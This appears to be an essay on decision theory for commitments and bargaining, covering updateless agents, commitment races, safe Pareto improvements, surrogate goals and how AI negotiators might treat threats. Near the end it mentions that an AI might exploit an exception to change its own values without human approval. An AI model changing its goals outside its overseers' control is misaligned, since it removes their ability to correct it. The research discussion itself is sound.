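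If Ruth had known about the deal in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused Omega. The disagreement is over what she should do without such a contract.

People who would pay point out that the coin could just as easily have landed heads, with Omega telling the player that she gets nothing because it predicted she would refuse to pay on tails. She would then wish she were someone who pays on tails, and to be that person she has to pay when tails comes up. Their case is stronger in a symmetrical version, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and gives the player $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay end up with $9,900 every time, while people who always refuse get nothing.

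People who would refuse reply that Ruth knows the coin came up tails. She would have received the $10,000 only if it had come up heads, and nothing she does now can change how it landed. There might also be another predictor that rewards people who would refuse Omega. If it gave them $10,000, refusing would have been the better policy for anyone who thought they had more than about a one-in-three chance of meeting this predictor and not Omega.

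### Reasons to pay

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) asks what could persuade someone who doesn't already accept such policies. Ruth might have resolved years ago always to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to acting. But that gives her no reason to pay for bets she already knew she had lost when she made the resolution. Or she might care about what happens in the world where the coin came up heads, perhaps because she thinks that world is real, but this gives someone who doesn't care about such worlds no reason to start caring.

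A third possibility is that Ruth is part of Omega's prediction. Suppose that when the coin comes up heads, Omega predicts her choice by simulating her and telling the simulation that the coin came up tails. When Ruth hears the request, she can't tell whether she is the real Ruth after tails or the simulated one after heads. If the two are equally likely, paying has an even chance of costing her $100 and an even chance of earning the real Ruth $10,000. Its expected value is again $4,950, so she can justify paying by what it causes. However, this requires Omega to lie to the simulation, and Omega is supposed to be honest.

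In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far this reasoning extends. In Newcomb's problem, a player who has an even chance of being the predictor's simulation should expect $499,500 more from taking only the closed box than from taking both. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that was best beforehand is one that a person who judges acts by their effects can accept. The method can fail if a tiny change in the player's probability of choosing an act makes the predictor's behaviour change abruptly.

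The fourth motivation is that the alternatives recommend odd choices in other puzzles. But a theory on which Ruth should pay still has to specify which earlier beliefs she should plan from.

### Choosing a policy

The best-known theory that recommends paying is *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the theory compares whole policies, each of which assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility according to its *prior*, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and then follows that policy. The agent can still respond to what it sees, because the best policy may be to press a red button when a red light comes on and a blue button when a blue light does.

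A card game is a less fanciful example than Omega. Ruth draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Omar. He then states his honest probability *p* that it is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. If the card is low and she shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Omar will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 each time she draws one, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, he says one half every time and she loses 25 cents. An updateless Ruth therefore keeps a low card hidden, although showing it would save her 25 cents.

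She needs no contract or deposit to do this, as long as Omar can tell what kind of player she is. Updatelessness also covers deals that nobody foresaw, because the agent only has to work out what it would have committed to. So updatelessness can seem to make explicit commitments unnecessary.

Keeping to the plan can also require a great sacrifice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box sprays glitter that will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty unless Omega, a predictor that makes one mistake in a trillion trillion, predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one, in which case it contains a deadly bomb. The boxes are transparent, and the agent sees a bomb on the left. Given their priors, many people would favour a policy of always taking the left-hand box, which saves hours of cleaning at a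 tiny risk of death. But once the agent has seen the bomb, following that policy means dying. Critics take this as a refutation of the theory, while a defender can say that the agent made a good bet and lost.

### When should an agent stop learning?

Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and Ruth owes $100 if the digit is odd. Before she calculates the digit, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. If she then finds that the digit is odd, she knows it could never have been even. So if she expects such bets, she has a reason to choose her policy before doing the calculation. But calculations are usually useful, as Good's theorem implies for someone deciding alone. Under updateless decision theory, she should plan from her prior, but the theory doesn't specify how much she should learn before fixing that prior.

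Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this problem arises whenever agents try to predict one another. Letting an action depend on information can improve the choice, but it can also let others steer the action by controlling that information.

A version of Chicken from *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) lets us put numbers on this. The other driver moves first, and Ruth sees the move before she chooses. Most drivers can predict her perfectly and do whatever is best for them given her policy. A fraction *q* of drivers are stubborn and dare whatever she does. With Sauerberg and Oesterheld's payoffs, her two main policies compare as follows:

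- If she swerves whenever the other driver dares, the predictors will dare as well as the stubborn drivers, and she always gets 1.
- If she dares regardless, predictors swerve and she gets 5, but she crashes into stubborn drivers and gets −9. Her average is 5 − 14*q*.

Daring regardless is better if *q* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Ruth has to choose her policy using her prior for *q*. If she waited to infer *q* from the move she sees, predictors would already have taken advantage of her willingness to adapt.

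Her prior may be badly wrong. If she thinks 5 per cent of drivers are stubborn, she expects to average 4.3 by daring regardless, but if the true figure is 60 per cent, she will average −3.4. Records of past crashes would reveal the mistake. But suppose she also believes that if she let crash records influence her, other drivers would stage crashes to frighten her. She will then decide in advance to ignore the records, so they can't correct either belief. Soto gives the example of an agent that thinks about commitment races for three seconds, becomes alarmed and commits to aggression with no idea what considerations it has missed.

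Soto argues that others could still exploit her in the same way if she learned everything first and decided afterwards which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything she had learned.

### Is information really dangerous?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop this family of theories, objected to Soto's picture of agents that are afraid to learn. He argued that an updateless agent reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant unless someone is harming their own interests to punish it for knowing things.

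Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but said the difficulty is deciding which facts should affect its actions. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and their policies may clash. The remaining disagreement is about whether highly intelligent agents will find a way around this. Soto doubts that intelligence alone is enough. Making a Go program stronger helps it beat a human but not a copy of itself, and bargainers who get better at coordinating may also get better at tricking each other.

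Another participant in the discussion suggested that an agent ignore its observations but act on the results of its own calculations. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay Omega if the bet depended on a digit of pi it had already calculated, but the participant expected such bets to be rare. Soto answered that bargaining can produce situations with the same structure, and that other agents might not follow the rule.

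Soto also thinks the problem may be small in practice. No rule for what to learn is safe for every possible prior, but Soto considers it very likely that real agents' priors make nearly all thinking safe. The worry is about the exceptions, especially commitments an agent makes early, while its beliefs are still crude. Soto mentions unpublished results in which updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and eventually do well. These results assume there is little information an agent would be better off not learning, so they don't show whether that is true in real bargaining.

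### Possibilities the agent never considered

So far Ruth has had a probability, even if a poor one, for everything that might happen. But she might never have thought of stubborn drivers. *Open-minded updatelessness* is about what an agent should do with its plan when it discovers a possibility it hadn't thought of.

At first Ruth believes that every driver predicts her, so she plans to dare regardless and expects 5. Then a driver dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers may dare whatever she does. If she is a *closed-minded* updateless agent, she keeps to her old plan and crashes. If she just responds to what she sees, she swerves. If she is an *open-minded* updateless agent, she asks what probability she should have given to stubborn drivers at the start if she had thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability.

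If Ruth decides that she should have said 10 per cent, daring regardless was worth 3.6 and swerving in response to a dare was worth 1, so she dares and crashes. If she decides on 50 per cent, daring was worth −2, so she swerves. In both cases she only adds a possibility that was missing from her prior, and does not treat the dare itself as evidence about which kind of driver she is facing. The policy therefore commits her to whatever her past self would have chosen with her present awareness, and she may have to revise it each time she thinks of something new.

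A driver who predicts that Ruth would settle on 50 per cent can exploit this. He dares so that she thinks of stubborn drivers, and she gets 1 instead of 5. *Open-minded updatelessness* therefore considers a second version, in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would allow such exploitation. This protects Ruth from the predictor but makes her crash into every stubborn driver. The essay shows that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that was best by its improved prior. It favours the improved prior and accepts some exploitation.

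In the discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo objected that this allows another commitment race. Agents could rush to do outrageous things that others hadn't imagined, to get those possibilities into the others' priors. The reply was that Ruth would have chosen to swerve if she had known about stubborn drivers from the beginning, so she is no more exploitable than a fully informed agent with the same prior. That is true, but predictors gain from daring only if she gives the new possibility enough weight, and the theory doesn't say how much weight to give it.

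One proposed rule for assigning that weight keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. This rule can go wrong when discovering a new possibility also gives the agent evidence about the old ones. The essay also leaves open how to treat mathematical facts, and whether an agent should change its policy when it discovers better principles for choosing a prior. An open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, for example because others can predict a fixed policy more easily.

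### A small reasoner that sets the policy

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) divides the agent's thinking into two stages. A small reasoner runs briefly and chooses a policy for using the conclusions of a larger one, which runs for much longer. In the bet on a digit of pi, the small reasoner can't calculate the digit, so it chooses to pay. The agent then pays even after the larger reasoner has found that the agent lost the bet.

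The division also helps when the agent has more computing power than the predictor in Newcomb's problem. If the agent works out the prediction and then takes both boxes, it will find the closed one empty, because the predictor can foresee this. But if the small reasoner has already chosen to take only the closed box, and the predictor can follow that short piece of reasoning, the predictor will put the million in.

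The small reasoner gets more time as the agent faces further problems, but its time grows much more slowly than the larger one's. Soto thinks real agents work somewhat like this. A slow-learning part of the agent might spend years recommending that the agent pay Omega, then eventually stop. Soto suspects that no method can solve the problems this one leaves unsolved, because an agent can't both respond to a fact and not respond to it.

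Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it leaves open how long the small reasoner should run. If the reasoner runs too long, it will calculate the digit and refuse to pay. If it stops too early, it may choose a foolish policy. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski adds that the best available theory of uncertainty about mathematics guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed in a short time. The small reasoner would at least need to know how unreliable it was, so that it could choose to wait.

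The method also fails in a puzzle about a troll who blows up a bridge only when the agent crosses it as a random experiment, so crossing on purpose is safe. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually convince itself that crossing is a bad idea and then cross only as an experiment, which makes the troll blow up the bridge. Slowing down the small reasoner only delays this.

The hardest case for Demski is a commitment race between two updateless agents, which *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". An agent that decides from behind a veil of ignorance can coordinate with the versions of itself that might have seen something different. But it can't assume that other agents are behind the same veil, because each agent's veil depends on its own prior.

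## Can agents commit early without locking in conflict?

Two agents that can't assume they share a veil may still be able to read each other's policies, and each can then make its policy depend on the other's. Ruth's escape clause was an attempt at this that Omar could exploit, but some other conditional commitments are harder to exploit.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose Ruth and Omar have to clear the ditch only once, with the same payoffs as before. With no second year to punish the other in, neither has a reason to clear, so each gets 1 unit instead of 2. Now suppose each hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code. Ruth submits a program that clears her half if Omar's code is identical to its own, and otherwise doesn't. Both get 2 if he submits the same program, but if he submits any other, hers won't clear and he gets at most 1. Preston McAfee described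 a program like this in 1984, and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of program equilibrium in 2004.

Requiring an exact match is fragile, because one stray space in Omar's code would end the cooperation. Ruth's program could instead simulate Omar's, or search for a proof that Omar's will cooperate. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that no general method can establish what every possible program will do. The paper suggests using language models to interpret the other program's code approximately. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

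Even when agents can read each other's programs perfectly, they face a harder problem, because conditional commitments can make many outcomes stable but don't determine which one the agents will choose. Tennenholtz, and Kalai and colleagues in 2010, proved versions of a *folk theorem*, which states that conditional commitments can sustain any outcome the players could reach together, as long as each gets at least what they could secure alone. In Chicken, a driver can secure 1 by swerving, and the two drivers can share at most 6. So every division of the 6 units that gives each driver at least 1 is an equilibrium for some pair of programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the original game's equilibria remain too, because a program can ignore what it reads.

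DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how committing early can lead to conflict. Two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0. Suppose each person thinks the other's program will probably insist on its owner's favourite slot, but give way to a program that always insists. Each then submits a program that always insists, so the assistants choose different slots and both people get 0.

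### Making a clash less costly

In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around the disagreement. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as without the change, however they would have bargained. For example, two countries about to go to war over a territory could agree to a lottery that gives it to each with the probability that it would have won the war. The stronger country keeps its advantage, and both avoid the fighting. The countries commit early to a less destructive way of settling the dispute, but leave open who gets the territory.

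*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the idea with a friend who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow. The friend may not know how they would play either game, but may still know that whatever happens in one, the corresponding outcome in the other is better for both.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken in which the column driver has a third option, to concede. The row driver then gets 8 and the column driver gets 0, whatever the row driver does. The column driver would never normally concede, because swerving brings at least 1. But the total payoff from conceding is 8, and no other outcome totals more than 6, so both drivers could gain if the column driver conceded and they shared the payoff.

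Before playing, the drivers sign a binding agreement. Each then writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and they turn the slips over at the same time. This is a *token game*, because the slips have only the consequences that the agreement gives them.

| Slips (row, column) | Payoffs in Chicken | What the agreement requires | New payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | Column concedes and row pays 3 | 5, 3 |
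| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | Column concedes and row pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | Column concedes and row pays 4 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | A lottery: 5/12 chance of a crash, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

Every payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. A payoff of 5 stays the same and all the others rise.

Neither driver's bargaining position has changed. In the original game, daring brings 2 more than swerving if the other driver swerves, and 10 less if the other driver dares. The token game halves these differences to 1 and 5, so a driver should still dare exactly when the chance that the other will dare is below 1/6. If both drivers choose at random, as in the third equilibrium of Chicken, each now expects 3.83 instead of 2.67. A driver who is certain the other will swerve expects 5 either way, so she has no reason to refuse to sign, although she would have refused an agreement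 to toss a coin.

The agreement has to keep some risk of a crash. Suppose it gave both drivers 4 when both slips said "dare". Each would then do better to dare, whatever the other did, so both would get 4, and a driver who had expected 5 would not sign.

The reasoning holds only if players never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other player does, and if they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption seems reasonable for agents that care only about payoffs, but people might be bolder when playing with slips of paper than with cars.

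### Improvements without transfers

Some token games work without payments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), two countries dispute part of a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part or the whole seaway, and can back its claim with its navy or just announce it. Claiming the whole seaway is always a mistake for a country acting alone, because it causes international outrage. But if both claim it, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. Their total is 7, compared with at most 5 if they claim only the disputed part. By agreeing to a lottery that uses these claims to the whole seaway, the countries can turn a payoff of 5 for one and 0 for the other into 5 and 2.

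Observers can check afterwards whether the countries kept their promises, so a court or a concern for reputation could enforce the agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method is harder to enforce because each party sends a representative and gives it goals that differ from the party's own. Each side therefore needs some way to see what goals the other's representative has.

In ordinary Chicken, where nobody can concede, transfers don't help because three of the four outcomes already produce the maximum total of 6. The drivers can still gain by involving an outsider. They agree that if both slips say "dare", they will both swerve and each pay 12 units to whoever holds a certain security. That leaves each driver with −9, as bad as a crash. If an outsider expects this to happen one time in 36, the security is worth 24/36 = 2/3 of a unit to them. The drivers sell it in advance and split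 the proceeds, so each keeps a third of a unit whatever happens.

This is insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive money first and pay if they clash. The sale leaves their bargaining unchanged only if they make no other commitments beforehand, because otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also must not learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it how likely the outsider thinks a clash is.

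### How often do such improvements exist?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on two-player games with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. They generated 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine options per player.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Both players can gain | Both can gain but prefer different versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
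| Representatives with altered goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with transfers | 46.3% | 13.3% | 8.4% |

Transfers make improvements about five times as common, but in 71 per cent of the games where a token game with transfers helps, it can help only one player. The other player loses nothing by agreeing but has no reason to make an effort to arrange it. These figures come from games with random payoffs, which lack the structure of a war or a lawsuit, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often real opponents could use those methods.

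### Surrogate goals

An agent that expects threats can also try to redirect them by adopting a *surrogate goal*, a new and otherwise pointless goal meant to be threatened in place of what the agent originally cared about. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published it the next year and, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, compared the new goal to a honeypot.

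Suppose an AI system manages Ruth's house, and Omar again threatens to block the ditch. If he blocked it, Ruth would lose 50 units and he would lose 10. He demands 30 units, and the AI pays 80 per cent of the time, so on average Ruth loses 34 units and Omar gains 22. The AI now changes its goals so that it treats a purple gate as being as bad as a blocked ditch. Omar would lose 9 units by painting the gate purple. If the AI responds to this threat as it did to the threat to block the ditch, Omar gains 22.2 units on average by threatening to paint the gate, so he switches to that threat. Ruth's average loss falls to 24 units, because a purple gate does her no harm.

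The AI has to pay at about the right rate when Omar threatens to paint. If it pays less than about 79.5 per cent of the time, he will go back to threatening the ditch. If it pays more readily than it did before, he has a reason to make more threats. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as a major obstacle, since neither side may know how attractive each threat is to the other. If the paint really costs Omar 12 units, an 80 per cent chance of payment is too low to make him switch from the ditch to the paint.

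The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the AI doesn't strictly need to care about the gate, as long as it has a credible policy of responding as if it did. When others can't be sure of that policy, the AI can compensate them for the risk by making the new threat noticeably easier to carry out than the old one.

### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each player keep whatever program they would otherwise have used, and add a procedure for what to do if the two programs clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which agents A and B bargain over the values of a successor AI. A's original program demands a 50 per cent share no matter what. B's demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. A *renegotiation program* built on either of these works as follows:

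1. It checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its original program.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do to each other. Here they demand 130 per cent between them, and B sets off the device.
3. It looks at what each side proposes instead of that outcome. A proposal must leave both at least as well off.
4. If the proposals match, it carries them out. If they don't, the original outcome stands.

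In the example, both sides propose that each try to seize control without using the device. They still fight, and neither has lowered its demand, but they avoid the worst result.

If the original programs are held fixed, A can't lose by adding this procedure. If B won't renegotiate, or proposes something different, A gets what its original program would have got. If the proposals match, A gets something at least as good. This assumes that B won't treat A worse just for being willing to renegotiate. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues requires each player to be certain that the other won't do this.

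The proposals still have to match exactly, so the players might clash over those too. In a second version, each program outputs a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. A shared rule then picks an outcome from the overlap. In the meeting example, the first person's program accepts the first slot and anything worse for both people, and the second person's accepts the second slot and anything worse for both. The best outcome in the overlap is the third slot, which gives each of them 1. If the second person had been willing to accept the first slot, the first person would still have got 3.

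DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, players always do at least as well by being willing to fall back this far. Each player then gets at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those that nobody could improve on without hurting someone. In Chicken this is 1, the payoff from giving way, instead of −9. The guarantee is valuable when fighting is worse than surrendering. If Ruth and Omar are dividing 100 units and could each demand everything, each is guaranteed only the zero they would get by surrendering.

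To prove this, they also assume that when one player adds these fallback outcomes, the other won't respond by refusing something the first would have preferred. They defend this by pointing out that the fallback gives the other player no more than giving way would. The model also requires players to submit their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs and be able to read each other's code exactly.

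### Commitments that bind only after a delay

Renegotiation programs help after a clash, while another proposal is meant to keep people from committing to one by accident. Everyone registers their commitments on a shared platform, such as a blockchain, which records when each was registered. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, during which the person who made it submits a sealed decision on whether to withdraw it. Only the person who registered later may make their decision depend on the other person's decision.

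Suppose the period is one minute. Ruth throws out her steering wheel one second into a game of Chicken, and Omar throws out his a second later, before he has noticed hers. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Omar can file a decision to withdraw his commitment if Ruth doesn't withdraw hers. She files a decision to keep hers, so he swerves.

The seal prevents a second race, because if Ruth could show Omar her final decision, each would hurry to make theirs final first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns of a decision early cancel the commitment. Another rule lets the first driver make her decision depend on a later offer, so the two can replace rash commitments with a better deal they find during the delay.

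A delay longer than the time needed for checking would prevent accidental collisions, but drivers would still race to register first because the first would get the larger share. Rushing might even become more attractive, since a tie would no longer lead to disaster. The second driver to register could also refuse to withdraw, hoping that the first will back down.

The protocol also fails if people can bind themselves elsewhere, because someone who commits immediately outside the platform has an advantage over people whose commitments are still provisional. To prevent this, nearly everyone would have to use the platform or distrust commitments made outside it. They are more likely to agree to this before anyone knows who will be fastest.

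### Cheaper conflict can invite larger demands

A safe improvement is safe only if people keep bargaining the same way. If they know that a conflict will be less harmful, they may ask for more.

In the game between Ruth and Omar, each decides whether to commit to demanding 60 of 100 units. Without any fallback, each commits one time in five and expects 48 units. Suppose instead that renegotiation programs give each of them 40 units if their demands clash, the same as giving way would. A neighbour who commits then gets 60 if the other doesn't commit and 40 if the other does, compared with 50 and 40 for not committing. Both therefore commit every time and get 40 each, 8 units less than they expected without the programs. The fallback is better than getting nothing from a clash, but without it they would have clashed only 4 per cent of the time.

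The token game for Chicken avoids this by shrinking the gains from daring and the losses from a crash in the same proportion. Renegotiation programs make only the clash less costly, so they need some other safeguard against larger demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that people might impose before they agree to take part:

- *Participation independence*: Ruth's demand is the same as it would have been if Omar had not taken part.
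- *Foreknowledge independence*: Ruth's demand is the same as it would have been if she had known, before setting it, that Omar would not take part.

The neighbours who always commit meet the first condition, because each chooses a program without seeing the other's. They fail the second, because Ruth would have committed only one time in five if she had known there would be no fallback. This example is a reason to care about the second condition, although the Center says the precise argument for it is unclear. Meeting it may also require more planning, since an AI developer would have to make many earlier decisions as if the safe improvement were unavailable.

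Even the first condition is hard to check, because Omar has to know what Ruth's program would have done if his own had been different. The Center is investigating whether surrogate goals could avoid this difficulty, since others might only need to verify that an AI's goals have changed and that the AI controls the decision.

Someone might also refuse to take part and then bargain harder against those who do. One answer is to offer the fallback only to people who don't bargain harder. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the published version of the second renegotiation procedure offers the fallback too freely, so an aggressive opponent has little to lose. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, though the Center hasn't confirmed it formally. Opponents may also react to crude information, such as whether someone uses safe improvements at all, because they worry that looking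 at the details would let others exploit them. A later post in the Center's *Research* list adds that an agent may opt out to signal aggressiveness.

### Which improvement, and compared with what?

The drivers who could share the proceeds of conceding have more than one safe agreement available. They could add 2 units to each of the row driver's payoffs and leave the column driver's alone, or do the reverse. Either way, their combined payoff never exceeds 8, so transfers can produce the new payoffs. But the drivers have to bargain over who gets the extra 2 units, and if they can't agree, they play the original game and risk a crash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*.

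The results on random games suggest that transfers make the problem worse, because players can use them to shift gains between themselves. Announcing sets of acceptable outcomes solves part of the problem, since the players no longer have to name the same improvement. But DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may still fail to agree on anything better than the guaranteed minimum.

Oesterheld has raised a different objection. A token game may be better for both drivers than ordinary Chicken, but a driver might prefer some other commitment to either. If the row driver expects that throwing out her steering wheel will make the column driver swerve, she may prefer to do that and keep the 5 units rather than sign an agreement that might leave her with 3.

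Renegotiation programs are one answer to this objection. A player can add the renegotiation procedure to any program, including one that always dares, so whatever commitment she prefers, she can ask whether the procedure would improve it. Another answer is to adopt the safe improvement first and consider other commitments afterwards.

### What has to come first

The order in which an agent makes commitments matters especially for surrogate goals. Suppose Ruth's AI plans to start caring about the colour of Omar's gate next month, but decides today how it will respond to his threats. Today it doesn't mind a purple gate, so it sees no harm in refusing every demand that Omar backs with a threat to paint. Omar can foresee this, so he will keep threatening the ditch. If the AI adopts the new goal first, it will count a purple gate as a loss when it decides how firmly to resist, and it will be as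 cautious as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. This order is more likely to be necessary if people insist on foreknowledge independence.

Timing may matter for other safe improvements too. The existing proofs assume that both sides commit simultaneously. If it is harder to give an opponent a reason to join once one side has moved, an agent that waits too long could lose its chance. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but it is still checking this.

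Earlier commitments can also rule out safe improvements by accident. An AI system might hastily promise to carry out every threat exactly as stated, which would prevent it from using a less harmful substitute. The Center gives the example of developers who worry that an AI will drift from its intended goals, and so forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. The exception would need careful wording, since an AI that wanted to change its goals for other reasons might try to use it.

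The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without being encouraged to, but it doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on when conflicts could be catastrophic. For now, it mainly asks developers to preserve the option of using them where this is easy, and it is testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule them out. In the version of its plans posted online for discussion, the Center also warns that trying to avoid premature commitments could delay the ones that make safe improvements possible.

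## How should AI systems handle threats and demands?

Suppose Ruth and Omar each let an AI agent negotiate for them over the ditch. Omar's agent tells Ruth's that Omar will block the ditch on Friday unless Ruth pays 30 units. How Ruth's agent should respond depends partly on whether this counts as a threat.

### Threats, warnings and hard bargaining

Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a statement that the speaker will do something if the other person doesn't comply, even though the speaker would plainly prefer not to do it when the time comes. If the speaker would want to do it, Schelling calls the statement a warning. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because calling them is in her interest. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat. A true warning can help both sides by preventing an outcome that neither wants.

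A hard bargainer, like someone making a threat, says he will do something he would prefer not to do. Suppose Omar offers Ruth his spare pump, worth 100 units to her and nothing to him, for 90 units or not at all. If she refuses, he would rather sell it for less than keep it. But unlike a threat that is carried out, keeping the pump leaves Ruth no worse off than if he had never mentioned it.

| What Omar says he will do if Ruth refuses | Would he want to do it then? | Would it leave her worse off than if he had kept away? |
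| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the ditch unless she pays (threat) | No | Yes |
| Build a wall that protects his cellar but sends water towards hers, unless she clears her half of the ditch (warning) | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the pump unless she pays 90 units (hard bargaining) | No | No |

An agent that resists threats but listens to warnings has to work out what the other side wants, and people can change what they want on purpose. Schelling points out that if somebody binds himself before sending a message, the message is in effect a warning. Suppose Omar signs a contract to pay a third party 40 units if Ruth refuses him and he leaves the ditch open. On Friday he will really prefer to block it, since that costs him only 10. If Ruth's agent considers only what Omar wants now, it will mistake his message for a warning and pay. To avoid this, the agent also has to consider whether Omar would have signed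 the contract if he had expected Ruth to refuse.

It can be just as hard to agree on what "worse off" means. *Coercion*, a 2026 teaching handout, describes how the philosophers Robert Nozick and Harry Frankfurt disagreed about this. Nozick compared a proposal with what would happen in the normal course of events. Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

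Suppose Omar has let Ruth use his well for free for ten years, and now says he will close it unless she pays 5 units a year. If free water is the normal course of events, he is threatening to take it away. If he is like the merchant, he is only making a worse offer than before. Ruth's agent might take the first view and refuse to pay because it never gives in to threats. Omar's agent might take the second view and close the well because it never gives in to demands for free water. Both neighbours would lose, although neither agent thought it was the aggressor.

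### Refusing as a policy

Blocking the ditch would cost Ruth 50 units and Omar 10. Once Omar has made his threat, and if she is sure he will carry it out, paying 30 is better for her than refusing. The benefit of refusing comes earlier, when Omar is deciding whether to threaten her. If he expects her agent to pay with probability *a*, and intends to carry out the threat otherwise, making it brings him an average of

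30*a* − 10(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 10

This is negative if *a* is below one quarter, so if Omar knows that her agent pays less often than that, he does better to leave her alone. An AI agent's policy may be easier to learn than a person's, because anyone with access to the same model can test threats on it beforehand. That makes a firm policy a better deterrent, but it also makes a weak one easier to exploit.

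The policy doesn't deter people who have already committed to their threats without considering how she would respond. Let *s* be their share of the people who could threaten her, and suppose the rest make threats only when they expect to gain. If her agent always gives in, everyone threatens her and she loses 30 units each time. If it always refuses, only the committed people threaten her, and she loses 50*s* units on average. Refusing is better as long as *s* is below 60 per cent. Giving in slightly less than a quarter of the time is better still, because it deters the same people and reduces her average loss to a little over 45*s*.

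Ruth can't assume that *s* is small, because Omar may ignore her policy for the same reason that she ignores his threats. DiGiovanni made this argument about unfair demands. Targets may have an advantage if many of them adopt the same policy, since someone who commits to threatening strangers will usually end up worse off. But a threatener who commits early enough won't have seen what the targets decided.

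Ruth's agent also can't dismiss a threat just because carrying it out would hurt Omar more than her. Schelling rejects that test, using the example of a man who threatens to blow his brains out over someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. Whether the threat should be taken seriously depends only on whether he has arranged things so that he must carry it out. Schelling adds that people make mistakes, so a threatener has to allow for the chance that his target will ignore even a binding threat. The more carrying it out would hurt him, the more that chance should deter him from making it.

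### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Refusing every unfair demand can prevent many agreements when people honestly disagree about what is fair. The alternative, which DiGiovanni criticised, is to refuse more often the more unfair a demand is. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, their owners get nothing if they fail to agree, and Ruth's agent thinks 50 each is fair. If the other agent demands *d* units, where *d* is more than 50, Ruth's agent accepts with a probability *p* just under 50/*d*.

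The first clear statement of this rule seems to be Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an undated page from an online reference site, which attributes the idea to private discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky. For 100 units, its suggested formula becomes

*p* = (50/*d*)^1.01

The exponent makes Omar's average fall gently as his demand rises.

| Omar demands | Chance that Ruth's agent accepts | Omar's average | Ruth's average |
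| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 |
| 80 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 |
| 90 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 |

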